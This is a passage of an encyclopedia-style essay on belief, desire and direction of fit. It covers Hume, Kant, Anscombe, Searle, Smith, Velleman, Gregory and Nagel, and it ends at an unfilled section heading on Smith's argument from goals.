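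Hume held that reason never opposes passion, so he had to explain why people so often feel that it does. He answered that some passions are calm, including benevolence, resentment, the love of life, kindness to children and the general appetite for good. Like most reasoning, these passions cause little felt emotion, so people mistake them for reason. Mattey reports that in a later work Hume gave the example of a man who is said to work hard "from reason" but who really does so from a calm desire for wealth. For Hume, what people call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones. Aristotle's self-controlled man, who leaves the glass of wine on the table, would be an example.

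The explanation is perhaps too convenient for Hume, because whenever reason seems to move someone, he can say that a calm passion did it. He also admitted that people know these passions more by their effects than by feeling them. But he had some independent evidence. Resentment may be calm until an injury makes it violent, and a mild concern for one's life becomes fear when danger is near. If the same concern is sometimes plainly an emotion, it is reasonable to think it was also a passion when it was calm. This argument is stronger for resentment than for a dutiful person's regard for what is right, which may never become violent.

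Calm passions also make it harder to separate an agent's beliefs from her desires. If people can mistake their own desires for conclusions of reason, the agent herself may be no better able than an observer to tell the two apart.

### Why morals do not come from reason

Hume used both arguments again to show that people do not discover right and wrong by reason alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls one of his arguments the Influence Argument:

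1. Moral distinctions can influence human actions.
2. Reason alone cannot influence human actions.
3. So moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone.

Hume supported the first premise from common experience, observing that people often do things because they think them obligatory and avoid things they think unjust. The second premise is the conclusion of the indifference argument, so that argument's difficulties apply to it too.

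Even if both premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Hume wrote that an active principle can never be founded on an inactive one. But a printing press can produce bus timetables that bring people to the bus stop, even though the press alone could not, because the timetables work only on people who want to travel. Moral judgments might similarly come from reason alone and influence only people who already care about doing right. To rule this out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Hume needs the stronger premise that moral judgments move people without the help of a further passion, and he did not argue for it.

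Hume argued more directly from the Representation Argument. He extended it from passions to acts of will and actions, and concluded that none of them can be reasonable or unreasonable. Since actions can deserve praise or blame, being praiseworthy is not the same as being reasonable. An opponent might say that a wrong action is unreasonable because it stems from a false judgment. Hume replied that such errors are usually innocent. A man who picks a bitter fruit believing it sweet deserves pity more than blame. Hume added that if wickedness were just error, a mistake about an apple would be as wicked as one about a kingdom.

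Hume's opponents also held that moral truths must influence every rational mind. He answered that "'tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". To prove that knowing virtue necessarily influences the will, they would have to show that it does so in every well-disposed mind, however much those minds otherwise differ. Hume thought this impossible, since we learn only from experience what influences what. This is his best argument for free combination, because it does not depend on passions having no content. But it shows only that nobody can prove the connection in advance, not that minds without it exist.

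### Kant's reply that pure reason can be practical

Immanuel Kant claimed to have found such a connection. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he agreed that much practical advice depends on desire. For example, telling a young man to save for his old age gives him a reason only if he wants to avoid poverty then. The rule against deceitful promises, however, applies to him whatever he wants. Kant concluded that "pure reason is practical of itself alone", meaning that it can determine the will without any prior feeling or desire. He imagined a man who says his lust is irresistible, but who would control it if he faced hanging immediately afterwards. Suppose the man's ruler then threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he must admit that he could. Kant thought the man knows this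 because he is aware that he ought to refuse. Kant accepted that a feeling, which he called respect, accompanies the moral law, but he held that reason produces this feeling by checking the person's inclinations. He called the question of how a law can directly determine the will "an insoluble problem" for human reason.

A follower of Hume can explain the man's refusal by a calm passion, such as a regard for justice or for his own character. Both philosophers allow that he might refuse, so the example does not settle the matter. They differ about where his regard for justice comes from. Hume traced it to people's feelings about rules of justice that they devised together, and thought a being without those feelings could still reason perfectly. Kant held that a finite rational being cannot think of the moral law without respecting it. He therefore rejected free combination for such beings,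 but only in part, because someone who respects the law can still give the false evidence.

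## Anscombe's two lists and Searle's directions of fit

Later Humeans used direction of fit to tell desires from beliefs. Their favourite illustration comes from *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She wanted to explain how people know what they are doing when they act on purpose, not how desires differ from beliefs, and she never used the phrase "direction of fit".

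### The shopper and the detective

A man goes round a town with a shopping list. The list expresses his intention if he wrote it himself, or works as an order if his wife wrote it. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists contain the same words at the end of the trip.

Suppose that both lists include butter but the man has bought margarine. The detective has made a mistake in his record and should correct it. In the shopper's case, Anscombe wrote, "the mistake is not in the list but in the man's performance". It would be absurd for the shopper to answer his wife's complaint by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". Anscombe meant only cases where the mismatch by itself is a mistake. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, adds that the shopper has made no such mistake if he couldn't find any butter or decided that it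 wasn't worth buying.

Someone who saw only the finished lists and a basket that matched them could not tell which list was which. Laitinen makes the same point about beliefs and desires in *Against representations with two directions of fit*. A belief that it is raining and a desire that it should rain both succeed when it rains, so they differ only in what should happen when it doesn't. To tell them apart, an observer therefore has to see or infer how the agent would respond to a mismatch.

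Kim Frost and others deny that the lists are about direction of fit. Moran and Stone argue that practical knowledge has its own class of objects, and is not just the detective's sort of knowledge with the priority reversed. Laitinen replies that in this example both cases involve the items listed and the items bought, and differ only in which has priority. Laitinen seems right about the lists, but Moran and Stone may still be right about the theory Anscombe used them to introduce.

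### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought modern philosophers had an "incorrigibly contemplative conception of knowledge". They assumed the facts always come first and knowledge has to follow them, as the detective's record follows the shopping. But the shopper also knows he is buying butter, usually without watching himself to find out. Anscombe called this practical knowledge and borrowed Aquinas's description of it as "the cause of what it understands".

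Anscombe began from the question "Why are you doing that?" If a man answers "I didn't know I was ringing the bell", he was not ringing it intentionally. She concluded that people always know what they are intentionally doing, and know it without observation. In her most extreme example, a man directs the construction of a building that he can't see, and receives no reports. He knows what the workers are doing because he has decided every detail and gives the orders in the right sequence. She admitted that this is very improbable, and that people normally use their senses the whole time they work. But she thought their senses gave them a separate, speculative knowledge of what was happening to their materials.

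It is not obvious how knowledge could cause an action in this way. An efficient cause produces a change, as the blow of an axe makes a tree fall. A formal cause makes something the kind of thing it is, and several recent interpreters think Anscombe meant this kind. Schwenkler explains their reading with the example of Vashti, who is moving her hand, cracking an egg, making a soufflé and preparing her daughter's breakfast. If asked why she is moving her hand, she says she is cracking an egg; if asked why she is doing that, she says she is making a soufflé, and so on. Her answers order the four descriptions of her action from means to end. Another cook could make the same movements while preparing an omelette, or lunch. Without Vashti's understanding of what she is doing, the movement of her hand would not be a step towards a soufflé, just as chalk marks are not a sentence unless they mean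 something.

In *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, Newstead (2009) defends this formal reading. She argues that an agent's reasons determine under which descriptions her action is intentional, though they can't guarantee that the action succeeds. She also argues against two accounts that rely on efficient causes. Pickard holds that people know their actions by feeling their bodies move. Newstead objects that this feedback takes 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, whereas a teacher who has planned what to write on the board knows it before she starts. Peacocke holds that people are entitled to assume they are acting as they intend, because intentions normally bring about the intended movements. Newstead thinks this works better for someone already reaching for an apple than for someone who knows that she is going to buy apples tomorrow.

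The formal reading alone doesn't explain how knowledge affects what an agent does. Anscombe recalled that Wittgenstein had imagined leaves blowing about in the wind and saying "Now I'll go this way". Their thoughts might match their movements perfectly and still have no effect on where they went. Schwenkler therefore adds that practical knowledge must guide what the agent does. If the shopper means to buy butter and notices that he has picked up margarine, he will put it back. If he picked up the packet only to see what it was, he will change his mind about what it is. So Vashti's knowledge makes her movements part of cooking breakfast and also affects how they continue. It need not be an earlier, separate mental event that set her hand moving, which is how Hobbes understood the role of thought in action.

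Guidance also gives an observer some evidence about an agent's goals. In another of Anscombe's examples, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house, knowing that someone has poisoned the supply. He says he is only doing his job. To test this, we could tell him that the poison is old and won't work. If he wants the occupants dead, he will probably be frustrated or look for a better poison. Anscombe admitted that the test is imperfect, since the man might hide his reaction or give up the plan.

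### Making copies without knowing it

The American philosopher Donald Davidson offered a counterexample to Anscombe's claim that people always know what they are intentionally doing. A man is writing on a stack of paper and carbon sheets, trying to make ten legible copies. He doesn't know whether he is pressing hard enough to mark the bottom sheet. Davidson thought that if the man is pressing hard enough, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing it.

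Michael Thompson replied that people ordinarily check the sheets, take out the good copies and start again if they need more. A man who works like this is making ten copies from the first stroke, even if it takes him five rounds, and he knows throughout that he is making them. The reply depends on the fact that people can be doing something they have not finished and may never finish. It works for a man who can check and repeat, but perhaps not for one who has a single sheet to copy and one chance to do it.

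Schwenkler argues that Anscombe's own pump example supports Davidson. Suppose the pipe to the house usually leaks but happens to hold today. The man at the pump believes he is filling the cistern, and he would do something about it if he found he wasn't. He seems to be filling it intentionally, but he is right only by luck, so he doesn't know he is filling it. Some philosophers object that if luck undermines his knowledge, it also makes his action less intentional. Schwenkler replies that acting intentionally requires less reliability than knowing does, which fits how people ordinarily talk. A footballer can score intentionally from a distance at which she usually misses.

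In a further variation, a gauge shows the man the level of poison in the house's water. He sees it rising and so knows that he is filling the cistern. He wants to know whether the water is getting through now, and the gauge shows him that it is. So he learns by perception what he is doing, whereas Thompson might say that perception shows people only what they have achieved. Because the man uses this information to guide his action, Schwenkler counts it as practical knowledge even though it comes from observation. Schwenkler concludes that Anscombe made human agents too much like God, who on Aquinas's view does not get his knowledge of creation from created things.

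This matters for whether goals can be separated from knowledge. If Anscombe were right, nobody could carry out a purpose without knowing that she was doing so. The carbon-copy case suggests that carrying out a purpose requires much less. Schwenkler holds that the copyist must at least think he has a chance of succeeding, which is still a belief, though a weak one.

Practical knowledge also raises a problem about direction of fit. Anscombe imagined someone who says to himself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. She said the mistake is in what he does, as with the shopper. But his statement is also false, whereas nobody would call a shopping list false because the shopper bought margarine. As Adrian Haddock puts it, there was a mistake in the judgment too. Knowledge has to agree with the facts, even when it guides the agent in bringing them about. Newstead takes Anscombe to suggest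 that practical knowledge has a different direction of fit from other knowledge, but chooses not to defend that part of her view.

### Austin's nut and bolt

The phrase "direction of fit" appeared four years before *Intention*, with a different meaning. In *How to Talk*, the Oxford philosopher Austin (1953) imagined a very simple language for talking about numbered items, such as shapes, in which every sentence has the form of "1227 is a rhombus". A speaker may start with item 1227 and look for a name that fits it, or start with the name "rhombus" and look for an item that fits the name. Austin called this a difference in direction of fit, and compared it to the difference between fitting a nut with a bolt and fitting a bolt with a nut. A biology teacher might set the first task by handing students a water flea and asking what it is, and the second by handing them a slide and asking them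 to find the water flea on it.

Both of Austin's directions belong to assertion. They differ in what the speaker takes as given, not in whether her words or the world should change. If she calls item 1227 a rhombus and it is a square, she is wrong whichever direction she used, and she shouldn't try to change the item's shape.

Austin also distinguished assertions by where the "onus of match" lies, which is a little closer to the later idea because it concerns the source of a mistake. Someone who wrongly calls a sample magenta may be wrong about what magenta is or may have misperceived the sample. Combining the two distinctions gave Austin four kinds of assertion (placing, stating, instancing and casting), and in all four a mismatch is still the speaker's mistake.

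### Searle's five classes of speech act

The American philosopher John Searle gave the phrase "direction of fit" its present meaning. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), he classified what people do in speaking, such as asserting, ordering or promising. He separated an utterance's content from its force. "You will leave at six" can have the force of a prediction or an order, with the same content. Searle listed twelve ways speech acts differ and based his classification mainly on three: the point of the act, its direction of fit and the state of mind it expresses.

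Searle explained direction of fit with his own version of Anscombe's example, in which the shopper's list has beans, butter, bacon and bread. If the detective gets home and realises that the shopper bought pork chops instead of bacon, he can rub out "bacon" and write "pork chops". The shopper can't put things right with his wife by changing his list. The detective's list has a word-to-world direction of fit, and the shopper's has a world-to-word one. Searle dropped Anscombe's question of how the shopper knows what he is doing, and used the lists to compare kinds of speech.

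| Class | Examples | Direction of fit | State expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives | stating, predicting, concluding | word-to-world | belief |
| Directives | ordering, asking, begging | world-to-word | desire |
| Commissives | promising, vowing | world-to-word | intention |
| Expressives | thanking, apologising | none | varies, such as regret |
| Declarations | appointing, dismissing, declaring war | both | none |

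Searle wanted to base the whole scheme on direction of fit, but directives and commissives have the same direction and he could not find a way to merge them. He considered treating a promise as a request to oneself, or a request as something that puts the hearer under an obligation. Neither worked, because a promise commits the speaker to do something, while a request is an attempt to get the hearer to do something.

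Expressives have no direction of fit because the speaker takes the facts for granted. A man who apologises for stepping on a woman's toe is neither informing her that he stepped on it nor trying to make it happen.

A successful declaration makes its own content true. If an employer says "You're fired", the employee no longer has a job. Declarations usually depend on an institution, such as a company, a church or a legal system, in which the speaker and hearer have the right positions. Searle allowed exceptions for defining or naming something, which requires only language, and for God's "Let there be light". He gave declarations both directions of fit because they make words and world match without describing an existing fact or getting anyone to change the world later.

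An umpire who calls a runner out also makes a factual claim, that the runner was off base. If the call stands, the runner is out for the purposes of the game even if that claim is false. Searle called such acts "representative declarations" and noted that umpires and judges can lie in making them, whereas someone who declares war cannot. The two directions of fit could belong to different contents, one about what happened on the field and the other about the runner's status in the game.

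### Belief, desire, perception and intention

In the 1975 paper, Searle tied each kind of speech act to a state of mind. It is odd to say "I state that it is raining but do not believe it", because stating something expresses the belief that it is so. In his book *Intentionality* (1983), he applied direction of fit to the states of mind themselves. Kissine (2007) reports in *Direction of Fit* that Searle asked which bears the "responsibility" when mind and world disagree, and that he gave intention the same direction as desire.

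Searle used "conditions of satisfaction" for whatever has to be the case for a mental state to succeed. A belief is satisfied if it is true, a desire if it is fulfilled, and an intention if the person carries it out. Direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from the other two.

Desire and intention differ in another way. A woman who wants a glass of water has what she wants when she gets one, whoever brings it and for whatever reason. But if she intends to raise her arm and someone else hoists it with a rope and pulley, she has not carried out her intention, because the intention did not cause her arm to rise. Searle called such states causally self-referential, meaning that the conditions for their success include their own causal role.

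Searle thought perception differs from belief much as intention differs from desire. If a traveller seems to see a man in the fog, her experience succeeds only if a man there is causing it, but her belief that a man is there would be true even if she had guessed. So a perception has to fit the world and be caused by it, while an intention has to cause the world to change to fit it. Belief has the same direction of fit as perception, and desire the same as intention, but neither has a causal requirement.

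An intention must cause its own satisfaction in roughly the right way, and it is hard to say what that way is. Schwenkler imagines that the man at the pump works it to a certain rhythm, and someone else takes this as a signal to fill the cistern. The man's intention to fill the cistern has caused it to fill, but his pumping was not a way of filling it.

Kissine objects that "responsibility" is only a metaphor. If a farmer wants rain tomorrow, a forecaster believes it will rain, and the day is dry, then in both cases the weather did not match what was in someone's mind. Kissine asks why the forecaster is at fault and not the weather. Searle answered that we can correct a belief, but we can't "fix things up" by deciding that the desire was mistaken. Kissine accepts that rational people behave like this but thinks it leaves the difference unexplained. Searle also compared Cinderella, who takes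 her foot as given and looks for a shoe to fit it, with the prince, who takes the shoe as given and looks for a foot. Kissine doubts that this helps, because the forecaster also expects the world to fit her belief.

### "I declare the meeting open"

Searle later used declarations to explain how institutions exist. A group can make squirrel pelts into money by accepting them as money, in an example that Laitinen takes from the philosopher Raimo Tuomela. Laitinen does not dispute that declarations or collective acceptance can have this power, but argues that nothing can have both directions of fit:

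1. Direction of fit determines what should change when a representation and the world disagree.
2. If the direction is word-to-world, the representation should change, and if it is world-to-word, the world should change.
3. So if a representation has both directions, both it and the world should change.
4. But if both change, they will disagree the other way round, and both should change again, without end.

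Suppose the chair of a club says "I declare the meeting open" when the rules require ten members and only nine are present. She has said the meeting is open, but it isn't. She could remove the mismatch by withdrawing her declaration, or the club could remove it by finding a tenth member and properly opening the meeting. But if both happen at once, the meeting will be open while its chair says it is closed.

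This endless switching occurs only if both sides change at once. A defender of Searle could say that each requirement lapses once the other is met, just as when two people reach a narrow doorway and one steps back, the other no longer needs to. That would stop the switching, but it would not determine whether the chair's words or the state of the meeting should change to fit the other, which a direction of fit is meant to do. Laitinen also considers the view that direction of fit concerns how states tend to behave, not how they should. On that view, the two opposite tendencies would cancel each other out.

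Another defence is that declarations can't fail. If there aren't ten members, the chair has said the words but declared nothing, just as someone who turns out to be wrong never had knowledge. Laitinen replies that we can still ask what should change if there were a mismatch, as we can even for the beliefs of an infallible God. If the question makes no sense for declarations, there is little reason to give them a direction of fit.

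Searle did not take this view. He told Laitinen privately that declarations can fail, and that the fault lies sometimes with the representation and sometimes with the world. If a meeting needs ten members and only nine are present, the chair is wrong to declare it open. If ten are present but the secretary refuses to treat the meeting as open, the secretary may be the one who should change. Laitinen thinks a declaration is better described as two representations with the same content, each with only one direction of fit. The chair expresses an intention to open the meeting by saying these words and a belief that it is open. When too few members are present, the intention fails and the belief is false. The declaration can still open a meeting when the conditions are right, because something can cause a change without having a direction of fit, as a stone does when it breaks a window.

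Anscombe's man at the buttons raises the same difficulty. If he notices his error and corrects both his finger and his words, he will end up pressing Button A while saying that he is pressing Button B. As Anscombe held, he should correct only his finger, even though what he said was false. On Laitinen's approach, he had an intention to press A and a separate false belief that he was pressing it, so the two directions of fit still differ in kind. A follower of Anscombe may insist that the man made a single judgment, which was false in the way a belief can be but called for a change in what he was doing, as an intention does.

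## Attempts to say exactly what direction of fit is

Several philosophers have tried to replace Searle's metaphor of "responsibility" with a definition. They often start from a passage in Mark Platts's *Ways of Meaning* (1979), which Archer quotes at length in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*. Platts wrote that falsity is "a decisive failing in a belief", so people should discard false beliefs. He held that an unfulfilled desire has no such failing, and that the world, "crudely, should be changed to fit with our desires".

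Platts didn't endorse the distinction, and he suspected that every desire contains some belief. He also stated it only "crudely", without explaining in what sense the world "should" change to fit a desire. The sense can't be a moral one, because a man's desire to murder his neighbour doesn't make the murder right.

Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give an example that is a good test for any definition. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but only when they are doing well. She really wants them to win, but stops wanting it when she sees that they are losing. On Platts's description, nothing was wrong with the desire she gave up. This seems right, but it relies on the unexplained "should".

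### Tendencies to endure or disappear

Michael Smith tried to define direction of fit without the "should". In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he distinguished belief from desire by their functional roles, meaning what tends to produce or remove each state and what each tends to cause. "Very roughly", as he put it, a belief that *p*, where *p* is any proposition, tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*. A desire that *p* tends to endure, and disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. For example, a walker who believes that the path is dry stops believing it when she sees a puddle, but if she wants the path to be dry, she still wants that after seeing the puddle and may fetch a broom. Smith used this definition to defend the Humean theory of motivation.

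Sobel and Copp object that some beliefs survive contrary appearances. Fred sees enormous black clouds coming and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure it won't rain. Jim is certain that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance would change his mind. By Smith's test, neither of these is a belief. Smith could reply that a tendency can exist without showing itself, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile. This may help with Fred, whose confidence perhaps slips a little when he sees the clouds, but Jim seems to have no tendency to give up his belief.

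Sue's desire raises the opposite problem. Smith defines a desire as a state that tends both to endure and to prompt action. Sue's desire makes her cheer and buy tickets while it lasts, but it disappears when the definition implies that it should endure.

Sobel and Copp respond to the objection that perhaps Sue really wants to support whichever team wins. They answer that she can satisfy this desire only by wanting a particular team to win, and that this further desire is the one she loses. Smith had also suggested that a willingness to buy lottery tickets with the desired thing as the prize may be a sign of desire. But Sue wanted the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, which no lottery could award her.

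### What counts as a perception

People don't change a belief in response to a fact they haven't noticed, so Smith had to include a state of mind through which they notice it. Sobel and Copp argue that he had no good candidate. We wouldn't say that a driver perceives that the road is wet unless she believes it is. So if Smith had written "perceives that not-*p*", he would have used the notion of belief to explain what a belief is.

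Smith's phrase "a perception with the content that not-*p*" avoids this circle, because a person can have such a perception and dismiss it. But a perception that can be dismissed need not remove the belief that *p*. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead and has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith could require that the driver take the appearance as evidence of water, but taking something as evidence already means having a belief about it.

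The definition might instead mention a state of any kind with the content that not-*p*. A belief would then be anything that such a state can remove. Sobel and Copp reply that such a state can also remove intentions and desires. If a man intends to visit Paris and comes to want not to go, the new desire tends to remove the intention. If he wants to see Paris and becomes content never to have seen it, his contentment tends to remove the desire.

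The circularity may be less serious than it looks, because philosophers who define mental states by their roles often define several at once, each partly by its relations to the others. The accounts of belief and desire may therefore refer to each other. Sobel and Copp allow that such a theory could succeed, but they think it would have to distinguish belief from desire by many differences, including the inferences each takes part in. Smith acknowledged in a footnote that more than one disposition is involved. On this broader view, Sue's state was a desire because she cheered for a victory without, for example, making plans that depended on one. Belief and desire would still differ in kind, but a single contrast in direction of fit would not explain the difference.

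### An intention behind each state

Lloyd Humberstone (1992) thought that a definition should explain where the standard for a belief or desire comes from. He argued that it can't be the value of having the belief, since a false belief might be wonderful to have. A patient might recover faster for thinking her illness milder than it is, and she would still be mistaken. He proposed that the standard comes from the person's own intentions about her beliefs and desires:

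Belief: Intend (not B*p*, given not-*p*)

Desire: Intend (*p*, given W*p*)

B*p* means that an agent believes that *p*, and W*p* means that she wants *p*. An agent with beliefs and desires intends not to believe *p* if *p* is false, and intends that *p* come about if she wants it. The first background intention helps make a state a belief, and the second helps make a state a desire.

Babies and animals are a problem for this proposal. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl, but it probably has no intentions about its own beliefs, since that would require some idea of what a belief is. Humberstone might reply that the dog has something simpler that serves the same function, such as a mechanism that removes false beliefs, but that would bring his account close to Smith's, which appeals to tendencies. *The Guise of the Good* (Velleman 1992) raises a similar difficulty for the theory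 that to want something is to judge it desirable. A young child wants things long before it has the concept of being worth wanting.

People also have desires they would rather not have. A recovering gambler may want to place a bet without intending to place it. Humberstone recognised this and conceded that "intend" was the wrong word, but he did not supply a better one. The proposal is also circular if it is meant as a full explanation, because an intention itself has a world-to-mind direction of fit.

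Sue's case is a problem for Humberstone while the 49ers are ahead. She wants them to win, but a spectator hardly intends that a team should win a match she isn't playing in. Her desire fades later, but this doesn't count against Humberstone, because the intention in his account applies only while she wants the victory.

### Regarding something as true

Velleman argued that philosophers had looked at too few states of mind. Suppose a student assumes, for the sake of argument, that there is a largest prime number. She treats this as a description of how things are, not as something to bring about, so her assumption has the same direction of fit as a belief. The assumption is false, but neither it nor the world has to change. The same is true of fantasies. A definition based on whether the state or the world should change therefore leaves out many states that have the same direction of fit as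 belief.

Velleman distinguished the direction of a state from its aim. In belief, assumption and fantasy, a person regards a proposition as true, whereas in desire, hope and wishing, she regards it as something to make true. States with the same direction differ in what controls them. Belief aims at the truth, so a believer keeps accepting a proposition for as long as the evidence seems to support it. A student who assumes something for a proof keeps the assumption for as long as it is useful there, and a daydreamer keeps his fantasy for as long as he enjoys it.

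Some philosophers think that desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth, but Velleman suggested that it aims at the attainable. People can't desire what seems to them impossible or already achieved, though they can wish for the impossible. If the 49ers are forty points behind with a minute to play, he would expect even a loyal fan to stop desiring a win and only wish for one. If they are three points behind at half-time, a win still seems attainable, so Sue's loss of interest needs another explanation. Her state was still a desire, because she regarded the victory as something to bring about.

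This gives the right result for Sue, but it leaves unclear what it is to regard something as true or as something to make true. Archer offers a test based on inference. Someone who asserts that the office door is shut, and that Professor Smith is away if it is shut, can infer that Professor Smith is away. Someone who orders "Shut the office door!" can't combine the order with the same conditional to infer this. Beliefs, assumptions and fantasies work like assertions in this respect, and desires work like orders. If Sue believes that a victory would bring a parade, she can't infer from her desire for a victory that there will be a parade, however long the desire lasts. The test sorts these states well, but it works because what someone believes or assumes can be true, while a desire can only be satisfied, and a definition of direction of fit was supposed to explain that difference.

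### What ought to fit what

Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argued that Humberstone's account faces a problem like the standard one for Smith's. He returned to defining direction of fit in normative terms, such as "ought" and "reason". On his view, we have reason to change our beliefs in light of how things are, whereas our desires give us reason to change how things are. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes Gregory's definition of desire, on which a mental state that *p* is a desire if, when *p* is not the case, the state gives the person a "subjective reason" to make *p* the case.

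A subjective reason presumably favours an act from the person's own point of view, even if the act is a bad idea. The man who wants to murder his neighbour can have a subjective reason to do it although nobody ought to let him, so Gregory avoids the difficulty that Platts's word "crudely" concealed. The definition also fits Sue, because it does not require desires to last. At the stadium, her desire gives her a subjective reason to shout encouragement while it lasts. It is harder to say what she has reason to do if she is watching at home, where she cannot affect the score.

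In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017), Gregory described direction of fit as a contrast between two roles a state can play. In one role, the state ought to fit certain facts, and in the other, certain facts ought to fit the state. He thinks a single state can play both roles if the roles concern different propositions. For example, a woman's state of mind might represent it as true that she has a reason to read a certain novel, and also represent her reading it as something to make true. If he is right, belief and desire can have different directions of fit without being different types of state.

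Sobel and Copp had already argued against normative definitions in general. A definition on which we ought to hold a belief only if it is true, but may keep an unsatisfied desire, assumes that beliefs can be true and that desires can only be satisfied. Nick Zangwill (1998) tried to avoid the problem by relating each state to other states. On his definition, a state is a belief that *p* only if the perceptual experience that *p* would make it rational, and a desire that *p* only if it would by itself make it rational to intend to bring *p* about. But "perceptual experience" raises the same problem as Smith's "perception".

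Sobel and Copp's deeper objection is that these definitions reverse the order of explanation. Murder is wrong because of what murderers do, and its wrongness isn't what distinguishes it from other killings. Similarly, they think, beliefs ought to follow the evidence because of what beliefs already are. A supporter of Gregory could answer that some things are defined by the rules that apply to them. A chess bishop is whichever piece may move only diagonally, and players who have lost one can use a coin instead. But the coin becomes a bishop because the players agree to treat it as one, whereas a baby can want milk without anyone agreeing on rules for it.

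Paar also applies Gregory's definition to theories that explain value in terms of fitting attitudes. On one such theory, a thing is good if there are reasons to desire it. If a desire is a state that gives someone reasons to act, then value and desire are both explained in terms of reasons. Paar concludes that the definition suits theories of value that start from reasons. That would make it more useful to people who already accept such theories, but it doesn't answer the objection about the order of explanation.

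### Whether the two directions mirror each other

The word "direction" suggests a single relation between mind and world that runs one way in belief and the other way in desire. Kim Frost argued in 2014 that no single relation can be reversed in this way. In *Refitting the Mirrors*, Miracchi and Carter use "mirroring" for the assumption that each state on one side has a counterpart on the other.

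One difficulty is finding an "ought" that works for both beliefs and desires. A moral "ought" doesn't suit desires, because the world morally ought not to fit a would-be murderer's desire to kill. If we appeal to reasons or rationality, we need to know already how reasons for belief differ from reasons for action. Frost thought the best candidate was a bare standard of correctness, by which a belief is correct if it is true.

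This standard applies to every belief, but nothing like it applies to every desire or intention. Anscombe described a man who sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase that could be incorrect. Beliefs can also be about anything, whereas people can intend only their own actions. Theorists can match that range by comparing beliefs with desires instead, since desires can be about almost anything. But they then lose the close connection with action that direction of fit was meant to explain.

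Saying that the world ought to fit a desire can also sound petulant, as when someone complains that last year's jeans ought to fit him. The same goes for saying that the 49ers ought to win because Sue wants them to. They can lose without anyone making a mistake. If the quarterback throws badly, the throw is bad by the standard of what he was trying to do, not what Sue wanted. Frost concluded that the true counterpart of a belief is a performance, which can also go wrong by a standard of its own but is an event, not a state of mind.

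Miracchi and Carter report that in 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson treated desire as the mirror image of belief, just as action was the mirror image of knowledge. In 2017 he replaced desire with intention, because practical reasoning ends in an intention to do something, not in another desire. This change gives Frost some support, since an obvious counterpart to belief should have been easier to find. Miracchi and Carter also argue that purposeful activities have to meet standards in both directions. A carpenter, for example, makes the wood match her plan but must also adapt the plan to the wood.

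Frost's argument counts against the idea that the difference between belief and desire is a single relation running in opposite directions, but the two could still differ in kind. Someone could keep "direction of fit" as a loose name for several differences, but would then have to say which of them she was relying on.

Sergio Tenenbaum also thinks that direction of fit cannot define belief or desire without circularity, but he uses the notion to describe two kinds of inquiry, theoretical and practical. In both, people move from what he calls prima-facie attitudes to all-out ones. For example, a stick in water looks bent, but someone who knows about refraction concludes that it is straight, just as someone who finds a second slice of cake appealing may decide against it because they have had enough. Tenenbaum thinks the ideal of theoretical inquiry is truth and the ideal of practical inquiry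 is the good.

If the 49ers fall behind and Sue asks whether they will win, the score is good evidence that they won't. It doesn't settle whether to keep supporting them in the same way, though she might decide that losing teams are no fun to watch. Tenenbaum's distinction explains why the score matters differently to the two questions, but not what made Sue's state a desire before she asked either.

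## Whether a belief can motivate without a desire

Michael Smith wanted a definition of direction of fit because he hoped to prove that every motivated action needs a desire. Many of his opponents drew on *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), in which Thomas Nagel argued that a belief can motivate people without relying on a desire they already have.

### Nagel's motivated desires

Nagel distinguished motivated desires from unmotivated ones. Hunger is unmotivated because people don't reason their way to it. A desire to go to the shop is motivated if a person arrives at it by thinking about how to get food. Nagel accepted that anyone who acts intentionally has a desire to do so, but he asked whether a motivated desire always comes from an unmotivated one.

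Suppose a man buys milk tonight because he expects to want some at breakfast, although he wants none now. A Humean will say that he must already care about his comfort tomorrow. Nagel agreed that this is true of him, but only because the prospect of breakfast has moved him to buy the milk. For Nagel, this desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved and need not be a cause of it.

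Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, objects that this does not rule out a desire as a cause. Similarly, "she has sunburn" entails that she has been in the sun, but the sun still burnt her. Pigden thinks that "desire" also refers to a kind of cause. If it does, saying that the man desires his future comfort implies that something in him helped cause him to go to the shop. Even if it doesn't, Pigden argues, Nagel has refuted only a poor argument for the Humean theory, not the theory itself.

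Philippa Foot accepted Nagel's argument and repeated it using the example of a man who goes shopping today so that he won't be hungry tomorrow. John McDowell used the argument in his theory of virtue. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that desires never help to cause actions.

Nagel also thought that Humeans misunderstand prudence. Suppose a woman has a passing desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but knows that she won't want one by then. If her present desires give her reasons, she has a reason to buy a persimmon now, yet Nagel thought buying it would be clearly irrational. Humeans can't ignore present desires about the future, because they use them to explain why people buy milk for tomorrow's breakfast. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that a Humean can consistently explain both purchases by present desires. That leaves open what, if anything, is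 irrational about buying the persimmon.

Nagel could allow that two people with the same beliefs differ in how much they care about the future or about other people's pain. But he thought that a person who doesn't care about such things is making some kind of mistake, so he rejected free combination only for fully rational agents. Pigden imagines a Martian mantis that likes to eat human brains and knows that doing so is wrong. Some of Nagel's followers would say that the mantis isn't really rational if this knowledge doesn't motivate it. Pigden thinks this wins the argument too easily, by building concern for morality into the definition of "rational".

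### Smith's argument from goals

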